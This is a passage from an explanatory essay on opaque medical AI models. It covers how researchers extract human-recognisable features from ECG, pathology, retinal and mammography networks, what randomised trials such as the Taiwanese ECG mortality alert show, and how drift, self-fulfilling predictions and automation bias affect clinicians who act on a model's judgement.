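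A risk threshold set in one population can flag many more patients than expected in another. The original paper classed the riskiest 1.8% of each population as high-risk, which requires knowing the population in advance. When the researchers instead applied the Swedish risk threshold to the American data, it flagged 22.6% of the ECGs. Of these, 10.9% were followed by a dangerous rhythm within a year, so the flags were still informative, but a hospital expecting to follow up about one patient in fifty would have had to follow up more than one in five.

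The best evidence that the model detects something about heart rhythm, and not just poor health, is a comparison the authors call a placebo test. If the model only detected poor health, it should predict cardiac arrests with other causes about as well as those caused by a rhythm disturbance. Its AUC for the other arrests was 0.585, not far above chance and significantly lower than for the arrests it was meant to predict. But a referee noticed that in the Swedish data, recorded dangerous rhythms made up a smaller share of the bad outcomes as predicted risk rose. This could mean some of the deaths in the top group had other causes. The authors showed by simulation that the same pattern could also arise if the riskiest patients slightly more often died before anyone recorded their heart rhythm, and they mention both possibilities in the paper.

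### How much of the accuracy the slur recovers

The first referee found it surprising that one lead could be so important, and asked how well the model did with aVL alone and how well it did with the others. The team calculated its two measures of the slur in every lead and trained twelve new networks, each on a single lead. These are some of the results from the Swedish validation data, before the final retraining:

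| What the prediction uses | AUC for sudden death | Sudden deaths within a year in the riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Full network, all twelve leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |
| Network trained on lead II only | 0.82 | 3.6% |
| Network trained on aVL only | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Steepness of the wave in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Change in steepness in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| Change in steepness in lead III | 0.63 | 1.2% |

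An AUC of 0.58 is about a quarter of the way from chance to the full network's AUC. The riskiest 1.8% of patients by the measured slur died suddenly about three times as often as the average patient, so the slur does predict sudden death, but most of what the network uses is still unexplained. The authors reply that the two measures are only crude stand-ins for the shape, that the shape is only part of the signal, and that they intended it as a source of hypotheses about the heart. The figures come from a formula applied to the tracing, so they don't show how well cardiologists would do by eye.

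The table also weakens the case for focusing on aVL. The team had found the change there striking, and it recurred when they repeated the morphing, but the same measures worked about as well in most other leads. The network trained on aVL alone was among the weaker ones. People had noticed aVL because the change is easiest to see there.

Obermeyer's team thinks the signal's wide spread across the leads suggests a diffuse process throughout the heart muscle. This is weak evidence, because the twelve leads record the same heartbeat from different angles, and six are calculated from only two independent measurements, so a local fault would also show up in several leads. The faint scarring on some patients' heart scans fits the diffuse explanation better, but a referee asked the team to label the idea as speculative.

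The slur is easier for outsiders to test than the network that produced it. The team has not released the model's weights, citing uncertainty about European data-protection law, and a referee complained that this made the work hard to reproduce. But anyone with ECGs and records of later deaths can calculate the two measures and check whether they predict death.

### Tumour cells beside fat in colon cancer

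Researchers have taken this further with a colon cancer feature that pathologists have tested without the model. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn and colleagues at Google Health and the Medical University of Graz used 3,652 cases to develop a network that predicts survival from microscope slides. Its AUC for death from the cancer within five years was modest, at 0.70 in one group of 1,239 patients and 0.69 in another of 738, but its score added information to nine features that doctors already used.

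The team first found that familiar features such as tumour stage and grade accounted for only 18% of the variation in the score. The researchers then used a second network, which measures how alike two images are, to sort small patches of tissue into groups. The amount of each group on a patient's slides accounted for 73% to 80% of the variation. The group most strongly linked to high scores showed clusters of poorly organised tumour cells next to fat. After seeing examples, people could identify such patches with 87% to 95.5% accuracy.

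When a model sorts images into groups and people name the groups afterward, the names can be persuasive but wrong. *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, a study of age-related damage to the retina, guarded against this by interviewing two independent teams of eye specialists. Each team looked at ten random images from a group, each from a different patient, and suggested up to three shared features. The specialists could answer "poor image quality", so the interviews could reveal whether the model had grouped images by a sign of disease or by a shortcut such as image quality.

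L'Imperio and colleagues (2023) then tested the fat feature in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*. Two pathologists scored the feature by eye on slides from 258 patients in Italy and found it in 120 of them. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the feature died at 1.55 times the rate of those without it, and patients in whom it was widespread died at 1.87 times the rate of all other patients. The pathologists agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread. Because it was not widespread in most patients, some of that agreement would have occurred by chance, but agreement remained substantial after correction for this.

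People can see the feature, and their own scores for it predict survival in patients from a hospital that played no part in building the model. The separately built risk model that Schirris and colleagues tested also responds to the feature, and its heat map highlighted the cells bordering the fat.

The reason for the association is less certain. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 study of more than 4,000 patients from several countries, found that direct contact between tumour and fat was more common in a model's high-risk group. These tumours were also less organised, more often shed small clusters of cells at their edges, had more dead tissue and had spread to lymph nodes more often. Contact with fat may help a tumour grow, or aggressive tumours may reach fat more often because much of it lies outside the bowel's muscular wall. Adjusting for stage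 removes only some of this difference. To show that the contact itself matters, researchers would have to interfere with it, for instance by blocking the tumour's use of fat in laboratory models.

This success also does not automatically extend to other networks for the same disease. *Integrating artificial intelligence (AI) into colorectal cancer reporting*, a 2026 review, describes another model that predicted outcomes better than standard variables, although the biological basis of its predictions was unknown.

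### Learning to tell male from female retinas

A network had recognised sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.97, but nobody had replicated the result when Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues discussed it in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020). Several teams have since trained networks for the task. Heat maps pointed to the optic disc, the central retina and the blood vessels as possible sources of the signal, but Ilanchezian (2021) noted that conclusive evidence about them was still lacking.

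Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, treated the heat maps only as a source of ideas. They trained a network only on photographs of healthy eyes, so that it couldn't use differences in how often men and women have eye diseases. From the maps, they listed 14 measurable differences that might exist between male and female retinas. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine were significant. They then tested those nine on another 400, with a correction for the number of tests, and five were still significant.

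Male eyes had a greater total length of blood vessels, with more branches and branching points. Vessels also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The second test was important because anyone who tries enough measurements will find some that differ by chance. Delavari and colleagues criticize an earlier study by Yamashita and others for comparing about 40 measurements in a single set of photographs without correcting for such chance differences. That study's combined measurements identified sex correctly in 77.9% of cases.

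The team then tested whether people could learn to use the differences. Before training, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance and no better than 31 people without medical expertise. After a short training session, the ophthalmologists improved significantly, and Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that the non-experts improved as well. The average improvement was very large compared with the variation between participants, with an effect size of 2.63 standard deviations. The effect size does not measure how often participants were right, so they may still have made many mistakes after training.

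This experiment shows that doctors can fail to recognise a signal that is visible to them. They could always see the vessels but had no reason to compare their length in men and women. The ophthalmologists were told what to look for, whereas the cardiologists who mostly failed to learn the pattern in normal-looking ECGs had seen only the answers.

The researchers measured the differences in retinas, which does not show that the network relies on them. A network might separate the sexes by something else and still lead people to a real difference. It is also unclear whether the results hold elsewhere, because all 500 photographs in the two tests came from one Vancouver hospital, which had also supplied some of the training images, and the team had no data on ethnicity. The five features are probably not the whole signal. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy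 using retinal fundus images* (2025) suggests that eyes damaged by diabetes may show further differences between men and women, because networks trained on images of such eyes did well with little training data.

### Left and right breasts

Another approach is to guess what an opaque model relies on and build a simpler model that can use nothing else. Mirai is a deep network that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. Donnelly and colleagues suspected that it was largely comparing the two breasts. In *AsymMirai* (2024), they kept Mirai's early layers, which turn each image into features, and replaced the rest with a single operation that finds where the left and right breasts differ most.

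Researchers tested both models on 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients at Emory University's hospitals. The simple model had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year and 0.66 within five years, compared with 0.84 and 0.71 for Mirai. A difference between the breasts therefore recovers most of Mirai's accuracy, far more than the slur recovers in the ECG model. It also shows radiologists where to look, and they already check for asymmetry.

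But similar accuracy does not establish that two models work the same way. The correlation between the two sets of one-year scores was about 0.68, so one score accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in the other. Mirai must often rank patients differently from AsymMirai for some reason other than asymmetry. AsymMirai is also only partly interpretable, because it compares features from Mirai's early layers. A radiologist can see where the model detects a difference between the breasts, but may see no difference there, and the model cannot describe one.

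### Pain that doctors' grades missed

In the knee-pain study, researchers found a useful signal but no feature that anyone could name. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays, mainly by joint narrowing and bony spurs. Black patients in the United States report more pain than White patients with the same grade, and one possible explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress. Pierson, Obermeyer and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*.

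Pierson and colleagues trained a network to predict how much knee pain patients reported, instead of the grade a doctor would give. They then measured how far the racial gap in pain shrank when they compared patients with similar scores. Doctors' grades accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's scores for 43%. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. They concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from something in the knee that the standard grade leaves out.

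The choice of label made this possible, because a network trained to reproduce doctors' grades would also have learned to miss what the doctors missed. Unlike the slur and the fat feature, however, the scores did not give radiologists a new sign to look for. The researchers know that the X-rays help predict the pain, but they do not know which damage in the joint, if any, causes it.

Another possible explanation is that the network recognised race from the X-rays and predicted more pain for Black patients, who reported more on average. It would then appear to explain part of the gap without detecting anything wrong with their knees. Showing that the score predicts pain among patients of the same race would only partly answer this objection, because a network could use both race and real damage. The Dartmouth team that predicted beer drinking used X-rays from the same arthritis study, so shortcuts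 were available in these images. Whether the network detects damage or race matters to surgeons, because replacing a joint can help only if the joint is damaged.

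## Trials in patients and evidence from systems in use

Researchers can test whether a model helps patients without knowing what it detects. In a randomised trial, they randomly divide patients into two groups and give doctors the model's output for only one of them. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, illness and all other factors, including unmeasured ones. If fewer patients die in the group with the output, and the difference is too large to be a likely accident, researchers can conclude that giving doctors the output reduced deaths.

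This reasoning applies whatever signal the model relies on. Suppose a mortality model relied on the make of ECG machine, because nurses use a portable make for the sickest patients. An auditor would call that a shortcut. But if doctors examined the flagged patients sooner and more of them lived, a trial would still show the benefit. If doctors had followed the pneumonia model and sent patients with asthma home, a trial would have shown the extra deaths. Both models would look accurate in a retrospective study.

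### The mortality alert in Taiwan

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial of a deep network that estimates a patient's risk of death from an ECG. The trial involved 39 emergency and internal medicine doctors and 15,965 patients, 8,001 in the alert group and 7,964 in the control group. According to *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, the network scored every patient's ECG, but doctors saw the control patients' scores only after the trial.

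The system sent an alert if a score was above the 95th percentile for all the hospital's patients, as measured in earlier research. Patients in emergency departments and on wards are sicker than the hospital's patients overall, so nearly 9% of each group crossed the threshold. Syfrah (2021), a website that copies trial registrations, quotes the message sent to the doctor's phone. The message said that the ECG indicated a high risk of mortality, added "Please intensively attend to patient's conditions", and linked to the tracing and the prediction. It gave no reason and suggested no treatment. Chin Lin, the lead researcher, told Merschel, in *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?*, that the team did not know what doctors should do after an alert, so it asked them to take the alert seriously and decide for themselves.

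An explanation would probably not have helped the doctors much. In a later review, *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) show a heat map for a mortality model that highlights the main spike of the heartbeat. They concede that clinicians cannot readily interpret the highlighted area or use it to check the prediction.

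Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. Almost all the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, the cardiologist Eric Topol, who was not one of the researchers, puts the difference among these patients at 7 deaths per 100. Combined with the hazard ratio, that difference implies that roughly 23% of high-risk patients died without the alert and 16% with it.

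| Deaths within 90 days | Alert group | Control group | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, any cause | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| High-risk patients, any cause | about 16% | about 23% | 0.69 (0.53–0.90) |
| High-risk patients, heart disease | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01–0.56) |

The large reduction in the last row rests on small numbers, about one death compared with about sixteen. Each group had around 700 high-risk patients, and the alert group had about 50 fewer deaths from all causes, so roughly two-thirds of the reduction was in deaths that doctors did not attribute to the heart. The network seems to detect serious illness in general, at least in part, which would help explain this. In the control group, a high-risk ECG also predicted death from cancer and sepsis.

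High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care than those in the control group, and Topol reports that the alert typically led to a transfer to an intensive care unit. Lin told Merschel that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, because doctors were already treating the obviously ill intensively. Lin and colleagues say they don't know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths.

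### Whether extra attention explains the result

Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, told Merschel that the predictions themselves might not be responsible for the trial's result. Doctors spent more time with some of their patients and tested them more, and closely watched patients tend to do better.

The text-message alert probably works by directing extra attention to patients, but the opaque model may not have been needed to choose them. Alerts about randomly chosen patients would almost certainly have saved fewer lives, because only about 4% of all the control patients died, compared with about 23% of those with high-risk ECGs. But a simple rule might have picked out many of the same people. Among patients at higher risk, the network's score was correlated with heart rate and with the Modified Early Warning Score, which nurses calculate from routine measurements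 such as pulse and blood pressure. A third group, with alerts based on the nurses' score, would have shown whether the network added anything. The trial compared the alert only with no alert, so it supports using the system but does not show that its unrecognised signal was responsible for the benefit.

The patients did not know which group they were in, but their doctors did, because the treatment was an alert to the doctor. This matters less for deaths than it would for a subjective outcome such as pain, but it could have affected care in the control group, since a doctor could have patients in both groups. The trial underestimated the benefit if the alerts made doctors more watchful with everyone, and overestimated it if doctors attended to flagged patients at the expense of similar patients without a flag. Lin told Merschel that low-risk patients did about equally well in both groups,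 which is reassuring, but the patients most likely to be harmed by a shift in attention were high-risk patients in the control group.

The paper calls the trial "multisite", but Topol counts only two hospitals, and the registration copied by Syfrah lists only the National Defense Medical Center in Taipei. Members of the team that ran the trial also supplied the model, and many of them may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. The result for all patients is only just statistically significant, since the data are compatible with a reduction in the death rate of anywhere from 1% to 30%. According to the team's 2025 review, *Economic analysis of an AI-enabled ECG alert system* (Hsieh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost at $59,500 per death averted, with a plausible range from a small saving to $385,950.

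Even so, this trial is the strongest evidence that acting on an uninterpretable risk score can save lives. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed AI systems tested in live care up to May 2026. Of the six randomised trials it found, this was the only one with death as its main outcome, and the review rated it at low risk of bias. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial in an unrelated health system. Fourteen military hospitals in Taiwan already use the system, according to Merschel.

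### Trials that counted diagnoses

Most trials of ECG models have measured whether the models help doctors find more disease. The largest trial that Taj and colleagues reviewed is EAGLE, published by Yao and colleagues in 2021. It tested a network that detects a low ejection fraction, a sign of a weakly pumping heart that doctors normally need an ultrasound scan to find. The researchers randomised 120 primary care teams to receive the network's results or not. Among 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients whose teams received the results and 1.6% of patients whose teams did not.

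The network flagged 6% of patients in each group. Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, report that 49.6% of the flagged patients had a scan when their doctors knew about the flag, compared with 38.1% when they did not. The total number of scans hardly changed. Doctors using this model never had to rely on it for a diagnosis, because the scan showed whether the heart was weak. The opaque score only helped them decide whom to scan. There is no equivalent test to check a model's prediction that a patient will die within 90 days.

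EAGLE did not show that the extra diagnoses prolonged anyone's life. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the long-term value with a decision model, which combines the trial's results with assumptions about what happens to patients later.

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a similar model on 13,631 hospital patients whose doctors were not cardiologists. New diagnoses within 30 days rose from 1.1% to 1.5%. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, at 4.5% without the alert and 4.3% with it. Thirty days is a short time for treatment of a weak heart to save lives, so this result does not show that the diagnoses were useless.

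Doctors with the alert in this trial chose better which flagged patients to scan, without scanning more of them. They scanned 37% of flagged patients, compared with 43% in the control group, but 34.2% of the scans in the alert group found a weak heart, compared with 20.2% in the control group. Tsai and colleagues noticed that doctors with the alert consulted cardiologists more often, which could explain the better choices, but they ran that analysis only after seeing the data. Taj and colleagues judged the trial to be at high risk of bias. One weakness is that the researchers allocated patients by hospital record number, so staff could in principle have worked out a patient's group before deciding whether to order an ECG.

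| Trial | Outcome | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE, United States, 22,641 patients | New diagnosis of low ejection fraction | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Tsai and colleagues, Taiwan, 13,631 patients | New diagnosis of low ejection fraction | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Pregnant women and new mothers, Nigeria, about 1,200 patients | Weak heart detected | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| Flagged for atrial fibrillation, Taiwan, 520 patients | New prescription of an anti-clotting drug | 23.3% | 12.0% |
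| High-risk patients in primary care, England | Irregular heart rhythm diagnosed | 5.6% | 4.9% |

The English trial in the last row shows how a trial can seem more successful than it was. A model picked out people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and the researchers invited those in one group for testing. Among everyone the model had picked out, doctors found a rhythm problem in 5.6% of the invited group and 4.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the people who had the tests, the rate was 9.4%, about twice the control group's. But people who accept an invitation may differ from those who don't, so that comparison is no longer randomised.

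Hadida Barzilai and colleagues reviewed eleven randomised trials in cardiology and found that AI improved the efficiency of care more often than it improved patients' health. Researchers in most of the trials declared conflicts of interest.

Newer trials are testing models that predict future health problems. Decentrialz's *Proactive risk evaluation for cardiac implantable electronic device strategy using AI ECG* lists a study at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taipei that uses an ECG model to look for people who may need an implanted heart device. The study planned to enrol 11,492 patients between November 2025 and October 2026. The evidence for pancreatic cancer is at an earlier stage. The Mayo Clinic has begun its prospective study, AI-PACED, but REDMOD flags cancers so long before diagnosis that it will probably take years to learn whether acting on its warnings helps patients.

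### Sepsis alerts in ordinary use

Hospitals often introduce models without a trial. The best-known example is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the software company Epic built into its widely used medical records system. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

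The model was a form of logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical formula, and hospitals could not inspect it mainly because Epic kept the details secret. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before any independent team published a thorough check. Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the original model did no better than about chance when they used only scores from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Like Deep Patient, it seems to have partly predicted what doctors already thought.

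Other sepsis systems have done better. Taj and colleagues report that in an American randomised trial of 598 patients, a proprietary model's flag, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the intervention group also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the control group. The trial tested the flag and the message together, so the model alone may not explain the improvement.

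Much of the other evidence comes from hospital studies that did not randomise patients. A system called TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among those with sepsis, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a doctor or nurse confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between the patients. But staff may confirm alerts faster on quieter wards, or for patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat, and the adjustment may not fully remove such differences. At two emergency departments in the United States, deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the hospitals introduced a model called COMPOSER. The study compared deaths with an estimate, based on earlier patients, of what would have happened without the model, so another improvement in care at the same time could have contributed. Patients received antibiotics sooner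 only when nurses responded to the alert by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

A network of 19 American hospitals used a stronger design to evaluate its model of general deterioration. It introduced the system at different times in different hospitals, so those that already had it could be compared with those that did not. Specially trained nurses reviewed the scores remotely and called the local team when they were concerned. After adjustment, patients whose scores crossed the threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days where the system was running. The hospitals may still have differed in other ways, but a general improvement in medicine over those years would not by itself explain the result.

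### When scanners, patients or treatments change

A trial measures a model's effect in particular hospitals, with the equipment, patients and treatments of the time. Lin and colleagues enrolled their patients over less than five months, from December 2021 to April 2022. Their result is good evidence that the alert saved lives in those hospitals during that period, but it does not guarantee that the alert will still do so after the hospitals replace their ECG machines.

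A model can gradually lose accuracy when its inputs or its patients change, which researchers call performance drift. ECG machines, for example, filter out electrical noise before storing a tracing, and a different filter can alter the pattern a network relies on. Finlayson and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed who was in the hospital and the model was raising too many false alerts.

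A change of population can have a similar effect even when no time has passed. The 2025 review by Lin and colleagues describes a model for predicting death within five years that had a specificity of 75.8% at the American hospital where researchers built it. Its specificity was only 32.8% on ECGs from the UK Biobank, a large group of British volunteers. A hospital that kept the original threshold would have had nearly three times the rate of false alarms.

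New treatments can make a prediction wrong even if the machines and patients stay the same. If a new drug cures the illness behind a high-risk pattern, the pattern will still appear on the tracing but will no longer mean that the patient is likely to die. Doctors can often foresee this when they understand a warning sign, as they do with high blood pressure, where they know that drug treatment changes what a patient's history implies. Nobody can say in advance which new drug or software update will affect an unrecognised signal, so hospitals have to keep measuring how well the model predicts.

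### Predictions that change their own accuracy

Comparing a model's scores with what happens to patients becomes a less reliable way to measure its accuracy once doctors act on the scores, because the outcomes then partly reflect the model's influence. In the Taiwanese trial, fewer high-risk patients died when their doctors received an alert. A hospital that looked only at patients with alerts would underestimate the model's accuracy, because some of the people it had correctly flagged survived.

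The opposite error, trusting a model because it still predicts well, is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) proves that a model can harm patients after doctors start using it and still rank them by risk as well as before. For example, suppose a hospital gives a demanding treatment to 200 patients with the same disease, and 100 of them have a feature the model detects. Sixty of the patients with the feature die, as do 40 of those without it. The model correctly rates the patients with the feature as higher-risk, with an AUC of 0.60.

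Doctors now decide the treatment is not worthwhile for high-risk patients and stop giving it. But the treatment had been helping, and of the next 100 patients with the feature, 80 die instead of 60. Deaths among the others remain at 40. The model's AUC rises to 0.71, although its use has caused 20 more deaths. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved.

Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, because the model predicted a 60% risk of death for these patients and 80% died. It would not show whether the model had caused the deaths or the patients had become sicker. If the developers treated the gap as ordinary drift and retrained the model on the new data, it would learn to predict 80%, appear well calibrated again and give doctors more reason to withhold the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model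 can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it has not changed patients' outcomes, so passing both checks is no evidence that the model is useful.

A randomised control group avoids this confusion, because the model can score those patients without affecting their care. To keep a control group after the trial, a hospital would have to go on withholding alerts from some patients at random. That is hard to justify once a trial has found that the alerts save lives, but easier when the hospital has just changed its scanners or treatments, or developers have retrained the model, because then nobody knows whether the alerts still help.

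## Experiments on people who must act on a machine's judgement

A trial such as the one in Taiwan measures what doctors and a model achieve together, so it can't show how much the doctors' judgement contributed. Yet that judgement is the usual safeguard in medicine and targeting. If the model relies on a signal that experts don't recognise, the doctor or officer has to check a conclusion they could not have reached themselves.

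### How much a reviewer's approval adds

Suppose a reviewer approves or rejects each of a model's flags. How much an approval adds depends on how much more often the reviewer approves correct flags than wrong ones:

odds that an approved flag is correct = odds before review × (share of correct flags approved / share of wrong flags approved)

Consider a model that produces 100 flags, 80 of them correct. A reviewer who can see something relevant might approve 90% of the correct flags and 40% of the wrong ones. That is 72 correct flags and 8 wrong ones, so 90% of the approved flags are correct. A reviewer who cannot see the signal and knows nothing else about the case will approve correct and wrong flags at the same rate, so the share that is correct stays at 80% however many he approves.

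If this second reviewer rejects 20 of every 100 flags, he removes about 16 correct ones and 4 wrong ones. Losing the correct flags may be justified when a wrong one could kill someone, but raising the model's threshold would usually remove more wrong flags for the same number of rejections, because it removes the lowest-scoring flags first.

Reviewers who reject every flag they cannot confirm discard the cases people wanted the model for. If a hospital acted on flags from REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer model, only when a radiologist also found the scan suspicious, it would have fewer false alarms but would miss nearly half of the cancers the model finds, and possibly more.

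People can still improve a decision if they have information that the model lacks. A doctor may know that a patient has just changed treatment, and an officer may know that a family has moved into a building. Such information can show that acting on the model's flag would be wrong, even though the reviewer can't tell whether the model's recognition is right.

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Both have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification, together with a practice of defaulting to its automated settings, led to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes,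 which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of the opposite error. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently highly accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A good model may therefore make its users less likely to notice its rare mistakes. According to other research they cite, the best remedies encourage people to verify outputs independently, which people cannot do if they cannot see the signal.

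### Clinicians with accurate and biased models

In an experiment described by Physician's Weekly (2023), Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues showed clinicians nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without a model's prediction, to measure the clinicians' accuracy on their own. Others came with predictions from a standard model or from one the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see heat maps explaining the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

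Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. The gains and losses would cancel out if a hospital's model behaved like the biased one in about 28% of cases and like the standard one in the rest.

The explanations did not protect clinicians from the biased predictions. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour calls for better tools to show clinicians why a model makes a decision. But the clinicians could make these familiar diagnoses without a model, so they had their own grounds for rejecting a bad prediction. Clinicians would have fewer grounds for rejecting a prediction based on a signal they did not recognise.

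*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heat map. The second increase could easily have been due to chance, and some of the first may have come from looking at the scans again. The review also describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heat maps highly for clarity and trust, but the survey did not test the clinicians' decisions.

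Doctors can also go wrong by giving a prediction too little weight. In a 2023 experiment, the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists saw a model's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved their diagnoses, but seeing the probabilities did not consistently help. The radiologists gave the model's information too little weight compared with their own and treated the two as independent even though they overlapped.

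The second mistake is easy to make. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist's reading of an X-ray raises the probability for one patient to 50%. A model, working separately, also arrives at 50%. If the two had used unrelated evidence, combining them would give 90%. If both had relied on the same shadow, the probability would still be 50%. To combine the opinions correctly, the radiologist has to know how far the model's evidence overlaps with her own, and she can't learn that from the scan if the model is opaque. Researchers could estimate the overlap from many past cases and calculate the combined probability for her. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists' errors can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the model than to both.

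Advice in plain language does not necessarily help either. In their review, Taj and colleagues found one randomised trial of a language model. Access to the model did not improve the diagnostic reasoning of the 50 physicians in the trial.

Reliance on a model may also weaken the skills that doctors need to check it. A 2025 study examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced a system for spotting polyps. Before the system arrived, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it suggests that relying on a model can make people worse at noticing even things they are able to see.

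### Identifying aircraft with an algorithm's advice

Horowitz and Kahn recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by looking at the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten more aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden. They gave an answer, received a recommendation in most rounds, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from a human analyst or an algorithm, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

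Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They were somewhat more likely to do so when told the adviser was well tested. In the harder rounds, where a feature could be completely hidden, advice from an algorithm changed answers about 3.5 percentage points more often than in the easier ones. This makes sense, since people had less evidence of their own in the harder rounds.

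Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on their knowledge of AI, their familiarity with it and their experience of using it. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest scores had a 20% probability of changing their answer after an algorithm's advice, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest scores. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overconfidence among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot. The evidence for the last group is thin, because very few people scored that high, and only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

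Changing an answer can also be reasonable. In practice, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, where guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. Doing so didn't help in this experiment, because the randomised advice was right only about half the time however the researchers described it. The researchers could therefore use the description to test what made people trust an adviser, but not whether that trust led to better answers.

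### Whether military training helps

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They analysed mistakes only in the easier rounds, where people could check the advice by eye.

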